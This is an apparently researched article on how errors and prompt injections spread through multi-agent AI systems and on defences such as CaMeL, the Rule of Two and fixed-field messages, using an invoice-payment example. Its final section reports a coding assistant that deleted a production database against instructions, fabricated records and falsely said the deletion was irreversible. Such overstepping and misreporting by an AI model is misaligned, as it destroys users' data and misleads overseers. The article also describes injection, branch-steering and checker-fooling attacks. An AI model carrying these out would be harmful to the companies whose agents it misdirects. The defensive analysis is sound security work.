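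Checks, however, work less well when all the agents use the same model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists using one model throughout a system as a risk factor for cascades, because the agents share blind spots and are less able to correct one another. Suppose the checker always misses half of the errors because it shares the blind spots of the agent that made them, and catches 70% of the rest. It then catches only 35% overall, and the failure rate with checks rises from 5.9% to 12.4% for one agent and from 7.6% to 15.8% for four.

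Voting has the same weakness. If three agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 5% of the time, and the company pays for two extra agents that don't reduce errors.

Adding a different model as a checker won't catch an error if both models rely on the same false data. If the supplier's account number is wrong in the company's records, a second checker that reads those records will make the same mistake as the first. Doug and Mira similarly both relied on one Discord account.

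Shared data can also cause many errors at once. If each of 200 monthly invoices independently has a 1% chance of being paid to the wrong account, the company makes about two wrong payments a month. If instead one faulty update corrupts the whole supplier list in one month out of 100, the long-run average is the same, but all 200 payments in that month go wrong.

### How much extra workers can multiply failure

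Simple probability also limits how many times more often a group of agents can fail than one agent. Suppose n workers each fail with probability p, and the job fails if any of them does. If they fail independently, the probability that the job fails is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = p × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

The bracket contains n terms, and none of them is greater than 1. Therefore:

P ≤ n × p  and  P / p ≤ n

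So n workers can multiply the failure rate by at most n. The limit holds even if their errors are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. If the workers also make h handoffs that each fail with probability q, the limit on P becomes np + hq. For the four agents above, that is 26%, slightly more than the 23.3% calculated exactly.

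Kim and colleagues reported a 17.2-fold error amplification for independent agents. Their arrangement had three agents, so if any single mistake ruined the job, the group could fail at most three times as often as one agent. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. If a company's single agent fails on 5% of invoices, three independent agents would fail on at most 15%, not the 86% predicted by multiplying by 17.2.

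The factor of 17.2 must therefore measure something other than how often the system fails. Kim and colleagues' later definition, based on extra computational work, avoids the contradiction because the limit applies only to probabilities, while one error can lead to any amount of extra work or damage. Multiplying an assistant's error rate by this factor makes no sense.

### Fan-out, feedback loops and retries

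An error does more damage when one output reaches many receivers, a pattern called fan-out. Adversa AI gives the example of one wrong price that leads to a thousand orders. Fan-out doesn't make the original mistake more likely, but it leaves the company with a thousand transactions to correct. If the orchestrator in version B wrongly concludes that all prices in the records exclude tax, it may pass that conclusion on with every invoice. Copies of version A would make the same mistake if the company put that conclusion in their shared instructions.

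In a feedback loop, an agent's output affects its own later input. Adversa AI imagines a pricing agent that raises prices when stock is low and an inventory agent that orders less when prices are high. The pricing agent misreads 1,100 units as 1,000 and raises the price by 3%. The inventory agent takes the higher price as a sign of weak demand and orders less. Stock then actually falls, so the pricing agent raises the price again. In this invented example, the price goes from $100 to $298 after ten rounds.

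Whether such a loop gets out of control depends on how much the error changes in one round. If each round multiplies an error e by g, the error after k rounds is:

e × gᵏ

With g = 0.8, only 11% of the original error remains after ten rounds. With g = 1.2, the error grows to more than six times its original size. A small change in how strongly two agents react to each other can therefore determine whether an error disappears or keeps growing.

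Automatic retries can turn a brief fault into an overload. Suppose the payment service is slow to respond. The payer calls it up to three times before giving up, and the orchestrator then repeats its order to the payer up to three times. That makes nine calls. If a supervising program also restarts the whole job up to three times, there can be 27. In general, L levels that each make up to r attempts produce as many as:

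rᴸ calls

With 200 invoices waiting, the slow service could receive 5,400 calls, which would slow it further and cause more retries. SecureFlag lists retry loops and message queues that suddenly fill up among the ways a cascade causes an outage. The company can reduce calls by letting only one level retry and making it wait longer after each attempt.

### The conditions for growth in *From Spark to Fire*

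*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how one false claim spreads through a system of agents. The claim may contradict the facts or lack support in the material the agent received. The model represents the system as a directed graph, in which an arrow from agent j to agent i means that i reads j's output.

An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it. For example, if the orchestrator orders the payment on the assumption that finance has approved the new account, it has adopted the claim even if it doesn't mention the approval.

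Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t. The model calculates the next round as:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The first part covers agents that already hold the claim, which they drop with probability δ because they forget it, correct themselves or receive outside evidence. The second part covers agents that don't yet hold it. Each upstream agent that holds the claim passes it on with probability β, and the product ∏ runs over all the agents that agent i reads.

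Under this formula, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when more agents repeat it. If β is 0.37, an agent that hears a false claim from one other agent has a 37% chance of adopting it. If three agents repeat the claim, the probability rises to 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The formula treats these as three independent attempts to persuade it, even if all three agents copied the claim from the same source.

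While few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies, and the claim spreads further if:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of who reads whom, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, which measures how strongly the links feed back into each other. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with k subagents, ρ(A) is √k, or 1.73 for version B. For n agents that all read each other, it is n − 1, or 3 for four agents. For a line of agents passing messages in one direction only, it is 0.

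Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to experiments in which they planted a false claim. The last column gives the average share of agents that held the claim at the end.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Share holding the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.670 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.920 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Layered, with links within each layer | 0.850 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Decentralised | 0.370 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

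The agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it, so the criterion does little to separate good designs from bad ones. Two agents that answer each other have a spectral radius of 1, so a β of just over 0.025 is enough for growth even with the highest δ in the table.

The criterion also suits repeated discussions better than a single pass through a workflow. In a one-way chain of agents, the spectral radius is 0, so the criterion predicts no lasting growth. But the false claim may still travel from the first agent to the last, and a single payment to the wrong account is enough for the theft to succeed.

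For version B, the company can use the model to help decide where to put a check. If β were 0.67, as in the centralised experiments, β × ρ(A) would be about 1.16. Since δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, the claim would initially spread even if every agent dropped it after each round, because the others would keep passing it back. To prevent this, the company would have to lower β by checking claims before the receiving agent adopts them, or else remove links. This assumes that the fitted value carries over to a different task, which nobody has tested. The close fit to the experiments is weak evidence that it does, since the researchers chose separate values for each arrangement.

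An orchestrator can catch errors or spread them, depending on whether it checks what it receives. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an orchestrator caught some of its subagents' errors, but in Xie and colleagues' experiments, the central agent was a weak point because a false claim that reached it could spread to all the other agents.

Xie and colleagues then built a defence that works on the messages between agents, without changing the agents' roles or links. It records which earlier messages each claim came from, in what they call a genealogy graph, and intervenes when a false claim begins to spread. The defence prevented the error from taking hold by the end in at least 89% of runs. Because the error still took hold in up to 11% of runs, the company would still want a final check of payments against its own records. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how often the defence interferes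 with correct messages.

### A chain in which errors shrink

Errors don't always grow as they pass from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments across ten fields with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The agents worked in sequence, and each one received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer.

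The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported each one, using both text comparison and a language model's judgement. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. They define the amplification factor as:

A = last agent's score / first agent's score = 0.272 / 0.422 = 0.644

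A value below 1 means the errors shrank. This factor compares two agents in the same chain, whereas Kim and colleagues compare a multi-agent system with a single agent, so the 0.644 is not comparable with their 17.2.

However, factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between removing hallucinations and preserving facts. Perhaps the later agents damaged a few correct claims while deleting or softening doubtful ones. That might still improve an essay, but in an invoice, one changed digit in an account number would matter more than any number of better-supported sentences.

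The two studies disagree partly because they tested different situations. Xie and colleagues planted a specific false claim and measured how many agents adopted it. Jamshidi and colleagues measured models' own errors, and each agent in the chain had the original question and a reason to revise the answer. The payer in version B doesn't see the supplier's email and isn't asked to improve the order. A reviewer who reads the email and the proposed payment together would be more like the agents in the second study.

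### Predicting the spread from individual agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured each agent separately to try to predict how far an error would spread. Their method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. The scores cover factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source material and irrelevant content.

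For each agent, REPA fits two matrices to these scores:

x(in) = A × f  x(out) = M × x(in)

The vector f contains the inserted error and the changes in messages from earlier agents. The matrix A describes how these affect the agent's input, and the matrix M describes how the agent turns a changed input into a changed output. (This A is unrelated to the one in Xie and colleagues' model.) REPA then combines the matrices in the order the agents work.

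With only one kind of error, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader passes on 0.9 of an error, the orchestrator 0.8 and the payer 0.5. The part that reaches the final output is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

If the error can also reach the payer by another route, REPA multiplies the numbers along that route and adds the result. An agent that corrects errors has a low number and protects every agent that depends on it.

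The tests used three Qwen models and six workflows, including a line of agents, voting, debate and a hierarchy. The researchers inserted errors either at one agent or into data that all the agents shared. They measured how well REPA ranked the setups by sensitivity to errors, where 1 is a perfect ranking. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a good ranking does not give the probability of a wrong answer. A company could use REPA to choose which agent to improve first, but it would still have to measure how often its assistant pays the wrong amount.

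Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose which agent should receive additional documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over a system without them and used 16% more tokens. Some of that gain may come from the documents themselves, whichever agent receives them. They cite earlier tests by Huang and colleagues (2025), who also put controlled faults into multi-agent systems to measure their robustness.

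### Circuit breakers and rate limits

Engineers have dealt with cascades in ordinary distributed software for decades, and many of their methods apply to agents. One is the circuit breaker, a program that counts failed calls from one component to another. After a set number of failures, it blocks further calls for a while and then lets one through as a test. If the payment service is down, a circuit breaker would stop the 5,400 calls after the first few failures.

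An ordinary circuit breaker reacts to failures that the software can detect, such as a missing reply. Agents often fail without such a signal. An order for €42,000 instead of €4,200 arrives on time and in the right format, and the payment succeeds. Adversa AI describes this as a general problem with messages in natural language, because a wrong value can look as valid as a right one. The breaker therefore needs to check whether the results make sense, for example by tracking how many account numbers change in an hour or the total paid in a day.

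Snyk adds that monitoring should react to missing signals. In its server scenario, the warning was a drop in alerts. For the invoice assistant, it might be a month in which the checker reports no mismatches.

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Sotiropoulos recommends such limits, together with the separation of agents into groups, as ways to contain the damage. The most the company can lose before someone intervenes is:

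loss = payments per hour × hours until detection × amount per payment

If the assistant can make 20 payments of €4,200 an hour and the company needs two hours to notice a problem, it could lose €168,000. A limit of five payments an hour reduces this to €42,000, but paying 200 correct invoices would then take 40 hours instead of 10. A limit on the daily total, or a lower limit only for new bank accounts, would delay fewer ordinary payments.

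Both controls act on the payment tool, so they protect version A as well as version B. Researchers have directly measured the effects of checks on agents' messages, but the evidence for these two controls in agent systems comes from this kind of arithmetic and from experience with other software.

### Rollback

If a cascade gets through, the company has to undo its effects. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes a proposal by Chang and Geng (2025) to record each agent's actions and save checkpoints, which are copies of the system's state at known times. The system can then return to a checkpoint or take a compensating action that reverses an earlier one.

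Restoring the database to Monday's checkpoint would undo Tuesday's false entries, but it wouldn't bring back money that had left the bank. The compensating action would be to ask the recipient to return the money, but a thief won't. The company can make rollback more useful by holding payments until the end of the day, because an error then exists only in its own records for several hours.

Snyk recommends that each entry in the agents' memories record which agent wrote it and what information that agent used. After an incident, the company running the agents can then find and remove every conclusion that depended on the false data. Otherwise, an agent may read its old notes and repeat the mistake.

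### Independent checks and false stops

Chang and Geng also propose separate validation agents that inspect both incoming messages and finished work. Kim and colleagues found that review reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, far below the 70% in the invented example above. The two measures aren't identical, but a company shouldn't assume that a second agent will catch most mistakes.

A developer can measure what share of errors the system catches by inserting known errors at each handoff, a long-standing method in the design of reliable systems. For example, the developer could change the amount or the account number in 100 of the reader agent's reports and count how many the system stops. If it stops 70, the true rate probably lies between about 61% and 79%. Some of the inserted errors should resemble correct data, since a checker that rejects an order for minus three euros may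 still accept an incorrect one for €42,000.

A checker can also stop a correct invoice. Suppose each check does this 2% of the time. With four checks, the chance that a correct invoice gets stopped somewhere is:

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

With seven checks, one for each step and handoff in the four-agent line, the chance of stopping a correct invoice is 13.2%. Out of 200 correct invoices, the single agent's checks would stop about 16 and the four agents' checks about 26.

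A false-stop rate of 2% may be optimistic for a language model. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used language models to screen agent cards, one model wrongly flagged 5% of the benign cards and another flagged 46%. Screening cards is a different task from checking invoices, but the gap between the models is large enough that a company should measure false stops as carefully as missed errors. Ordinary code that compares an account number with the one on file produces almost no false stops, as long as the records are up to date.

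Snyk advises that systems halt whenever they are uncertain. This suits payments, where a delay usually does less harm than paying a thief. It suits network defence less well. In Sotiropoulos's example, the agents caused the outage by stopping everything at the first sign of danger.

When a check stops an invoice, someone has to review it. At five minutes each, 26 false stops would take a little over two hours a month, which is manageable for one assistant. The greater risk is that a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in invoice after invoice will begin to approve them without reading them. In Snyk's scenario, the company had introduced automatic approval to spare its reviewers this fatigue.

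## When separate agents are the safer design

Version B of the invoice assistant sends extra messages that a thief could exploit, but its reader agent, even if deceived, can only read emails and write to the orchestrator. Version A's single agent reads strangers' emails, looks up the company's records and sends money, so a thief who deceives it once can misuse all three abilities.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts agents with operating systems, which give untrusted programs only limited rights. By default, an agent has full access to all its tools and data and can call any tool at any time, even while an attacker controls it. This violates the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that each component should have only the permissions its job requires.

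### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text that makes the agent find private data and send it out.

One tool can supply more than one of these abilities. A mailbox contains private data, and anyone can send text to it. An MCP server for GitHub supplied all three, because it could read public comments by strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

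Version A also has all three. Its payment tool can send information out because a bank transfer usually includes a line of reference text. A planted instruction could make the agent pay the thief one cent and write another supplier's prices in the reference.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5 that support him. In coding tasks, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but a low success rate per attempt is still weak protection against an attacker who can send a hundred emails.

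The trifecta covers data theft, but other harm needs fewer abilities. An email that gets an assistant to delete the user's whole mailbox does damage without sending any data out. The invoice thief needs only an agent that reads emails and makes payments. Taking away version A's access to the company's records would leave an attacker less private data to steal, but would make the payment fraud easier, because the agent could no longer tell that the account number was wrong.

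### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

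Deleting a mailbox and paying an invoice both count as changes of state. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages a user's inbox. The developer could let it read only emails from trusted senders, which removes A. The developer could also run it in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To restrict C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have the user read each draft first. The invoice assistant has to read suppliers' emails and the company's records, so the company can restrict only C, by having a person or a program approve the payments.

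According to Help Net Security, the trifecta and the Rule of Two dominate how practitioners think about agent security. The rule can sound more reassuring than it should. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labeling every combination of two properties "Safe", but an agent with properties A and C could still send spam. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve actions without reading them.

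The rule also misleads a developer who applies it to each agent in version B separately. The reader has A and B, the checker has B, and the payer has B and C, so no agent has all three properties. But the system as a whole does, and the thief's claim can travel from the reader to the payer. Meta advises developers to break the attacker's path from A through B to C. In a multi-agent system, that path includes the messages between agents, so giving the payer a fresh context does not break it if the payment order repeats what the thief wrote.

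### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a way to break the path. A privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted input, mainly the user's requests. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs between them. To summarise an email, they work as follows:

1. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the controller passes the request to the privileged model.
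2. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

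The privileged model receives only the names of the variables. The one exception Willison allows is a category that the quarantined model picks from a fixed set, provided the controller confirms it is in the set. The email therefore can't change which actions the privileged model chooses, however persuasive it is.

Willison warns against passing the quarantined model's text to the privileged one, because the text may repeat the planted instruction. Version B does this when the reader sends its report to the orchestrator, so it lacks the protection of Willison's design even though it uses at least as many models.

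Willison's pattern needs only one agent. The quarantined model has no tools and chooses no actions, so it is closer to a translation function than to a second agent.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request. He reported no tests of the design.

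### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw in the pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan is unchanged, but the document goes to the wrong person.

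Their system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before anything reads untrusted text. For an invoice, the program might be:

```
email = next_invoice()
order = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
account = quarantined_model("Find the bank account", email)
pay(order, account)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities. Since the account number came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before calling the payment tool, the interpreter applies the company's policy, which might allow payments to accounts on file and send any others to a person for approval.

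The quarantined model's answers can enter the program's variables, but the model that wrote the program never receives them, so the email can't add, remove or reorder steps. The values can still be false, and without a policy on the payment tool, the program above would pay the thief.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated applications such as banking and email. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

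The company has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, employees get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them. CaMeL also doesn't stop a hostile document from producing a misleading summary for a person to read. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that CaMeL can also leak private data through side channels, where an observer infers a secret from how a program behaves, such as whether it stops with an error.

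CaMeL applies its policies just before the program calls a tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends it with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. Such a statement might require an account check before every payment.

### Tasks that are hard to plan in advance

The 77% figure depends on tasks whose steps a model can predict. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They built 60 tasks that all require such a change, with 560 combinations of task and attack. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first.

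CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. Two detectors of planted instructions often mistook the helpful instructions for attacks, and task success fell almost to zero.

Processing an invoice is more like the tasks in AgentDojo, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The planner can specify in advance that the agent will read the invoice, look up the order and pay. If an invoice covers two orders or requires only part of the money now, the program needs a branch for that case or a person has to handle it.

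*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear there. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks.

They report that this retained up to 57% of the performance of a large model, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated system solved 62 (57%) by that measure and 31 (28%) at the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to tasks such as payments, because a company can't usually try a payment five times and keep the best result.

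The fixed plan also left room for a new kind of attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. The program contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website while still following its plan. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a related attack in which the program includes a step for upvoting a particular forum post. A fake moderator's notice gives different coordinates to the model that locates the button, to try to make the agent downvote another post.

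CaMeL's policies are harder to apply to an agent that clicks on a screen, because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is displayed. A payment tool, by contrast, has named fields for the amount and the account, so a program can check each payment.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists Willison's pattern and CaMeL among six ways to build an agent that resists prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

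| Pattern | How it handles untrusted text | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but a hostile request from the user can still affect the choice |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any results | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
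| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge that one document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the text, and the privileged model sees only variable names | Change the value behind a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change a value, unless a policy blocks its use |
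| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not how the model words the reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads every file, a hostile file could contain instructions to send confidential documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can then do no more than get a file classified as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a real one.

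Free text that leaves the system remains a problem. If an email assistant uses a quarantined model to draft a reply, text planted in the original email can make the draft include confidential information in invisible characters. The draft may also contain instructions for the recipient's assistant.

The paper argues from ten case studies and does not measure how often attacks succeed. The case studies still show how each restriction limits what an assistant can do. For example, an assistant that tidies a user's files may not know which commands it needs until it has seen the results of earlier ones, so it can't always settle its plan in advance.

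### Messages with fixed fields

Sometimes the agent that acts needs to know what the untrusted text contains. An agent that fixes bugs can't do much without the bug report. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined agent report to the privileged one, but only in four types of data:

- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
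- true or false
- a choice from a list that the developer has written

They also limit how many values a message may contain, because a long series of numbers could encode text. Their shopping agent turns each customer review into two numbers from 0 to 10, even if the review contains a command to ignore the agent's instructions. One number is for how strongly the review supports the product, and the other is for how relevant it is.

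Jacob and colleagues report that attacks never succeeded in their three case studies, which covered shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs. But they don't count false information as prompt injection. A fake review can still earn a score of 10 and persuade the agent to buy a bad product.

For the invoice assistant, false information is the main danger. Suppose the reader may send only this message:

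| Field | Type | Value after the thief's email |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Whole number | 1183 |
| Amount in cents | Whole number | 420000 |
| Account | Whole number | The thief's account |
| Approved by finance | True or false | True |

Every value has the right type. The message can't carry an instruction for the payer to forward the supplier list, but it contains the false account number, and a single true-or-false field can convey the false approval. Fixed fields therefore don't prevent this theft if the receiving agent trusts their contents.

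The company can fix this by deleting the last two fields. A program then uses the order number to find the supplier's account in the company's records, and checks that the amount matches the agreed price. A deceived reader could still make the company pay the real supplier too early, but it couldn't send the money to the thief. When a supplier does change banks, an employee can phone the number already on file and update the records.

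Fixed fields also let the developer work out everything a deceived reader could say. With 50 open orders and a choice of three actions (pay, ask a person or ignore), there are:

50 × 3 = 150 possible messages

The developer can decide in advance what should happen in each case. This is impossible with free text.

Even short text fields carry some risk. In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting a coding agent read function names of up to 30 characters. In his review of the paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025), Willison doubts this is safe, because a function's name could itself read like an order to delete files. A list of known suppliers would be safer than a text field for suppliers' names.

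If the developer adds a field for comments, most of the separation disappears, because the orchestrator again reads the thief's claims, perhaps paraphrased by the reader. The reader still can't call the payment tool, so the thief has to deceive more than one agent, but this adds protection only if the other agents sometimes refuse.

### Restricting a single agent

Permissions can also protect a system that has only one agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. A program called Progent controls those actions by checking every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs.

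Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications. They ran the experiment three times.

| Application | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% and 1.9% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% and 10.8% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
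| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% and 0.0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

In the banking application, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks, which is encouraging for an assistant that makes payments. In the other two applications, it roughly halved the number of completed tasks. It also required about 15 times as many model calls, because a language model writes Progent's rules and revises them during the task.

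The researchers then tried to deceive that rule-writing model by presenting the harmful action as already authorised. The average success rate of attacks fell slightly, to 2.6%, perhaps because the politer wording also persuaded the agent less often. They warn that a stronger attack might succeed more often. They work for a security company that is building similar products, and their results have not been peer reviewed.

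Separate agents can make the rules easier to write. Li and colleagues found that Progent completed far fewer tasks when an agent had many tools, because it was hard to decide which tools each task needed. An agent that only opens emails needs one short rule. If each agent also runs as a separate program with its own credentials, a mistake in that rule doesn't give the email agent access to the payment service.

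### A second model as a checker

The other argument for several agents is that one can catch another's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models read each invoice separately, the first is wrong with probability p and the second with probability q. The probability that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent. When p and q are equal, it is 1 if the models always fail on the same invoices. If each is wrong 5% of the time, the results are:

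| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Share of the first model's errors on which the second is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes joint errors almost five times as common as with independent models. The table shows the worst case, because the company can still notice a disagreement when the two models give different wrong answers.

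The computer-use experiment suggests that repeated attempts by one system fail together. The isolated system solved 28.4% of the 109 tasks at the first attempt. If every attempt had an independent 28.4% chance, five attempts would solve:

1 − 0.716⁵ = 81%

The actual figure was 57%, so the system failed some tasks repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote very similar plans each time. They also found that further attempts rarely succeeded where earlier ones had failed, so asking the same model again is a poor check.

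A different model should be a better checker, at least against some attacks. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier research that found images designed to fool one model often don't fool another. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the code behind a web page and GPT-5 to check the screenshot, but their attacks still got through. The checkers couldn't reliably distinguish a fake cookie notice from a real one. In another attack, altered pixels in an advertisement made the first model give a false location with a plausible explanation, and the checkers accepted it even when the researchers had set them to be very suspicious. Adding the checkers raised token use from 1.9 times that of an undefended agent to 6.6 times.

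These experiments don't show how often two models misread the same invoice, whether they come from the same family or different ones. A company can measure this by giving two models 400 old invoices with known answers. If each misreads 20 and their errors are independent, they should both misread about one invoice. If they both misread ten, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is about 0.47, and the second model correctly reads only half of the invoices the first one misread.

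A checker that reads the supplier's email is also exposed to the thief's text, which can contain instructions for both models. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of twelve defences that worked on the model or its text, including several detectors. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who knew how the defences worked succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

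### When an ordinary program checks better

A program is the better checker when the right answer follows from data the company already trusts, such as the account number on file, because it gives the same answer regardless of what an email contains.

Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor, a term that dates from the 1970s. It must check every action, be impossible for an attacker to alter, and be small enough for people to verify that it works. A language model fails the last requirement. Narisetty and colleagues found that most of the recent defences they compared leave the final decision to a program, although some still use a model to write the rules.

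The program depends on correct labels. If someone copies a supplier's email into the company's instructions, the program may treat the thief's words as the company's own. Narisetty and colleagues consider this a weakness of every such system they surveyed, including when the text comes from another agent.

A program can't easily tell whether an email mentions a credit from an earlier order, or whether the work described on an invoice is what the company ordered. The company can give those questions to a second model and let it stop a payment, but not approve one the program has rejected. If the thief deceives the second model, that model may miss a warning sign or hold up a genuine invoice, but it can't send money to an account that isn't on file.

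## Recorded failures, and which of them needed more than one agent

One way to judge whether using several AI agents contributed to a reported harm is to imagine the same events with only one agent. If that agent could still have done the damage, a single-agent design would not have prevented it. In most of the well-known cases, one agent with too many permissions was enough. The main exception is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, though even there individual agents carried out some of the decisive steps.

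### One agent was enough

In EchoLeak (2025), hidden prompts caused an office assistant to leak data. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite this case for OWASP's first entry. The assistant had all three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta, so no second agent had to relay the instruction.

Help Net Security describes a 2025 failure that involved no attacker. A coding assistant at Replit, a company that offers software development tools, deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. It also fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion could not be undone. A reviewing agent might have prevented the deletion, but only if the assistant had needed the reviewer's approval to delete anything. Removing the assistant's permission to delete data would have been simpler and more reliable.

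The false report that the database was beyond recovery would have been a greater problem with more agents. An orchestrator that received it from a subagent might have started to rebuild the data from the fictional records, whereas a person could have asked an engineer to check.

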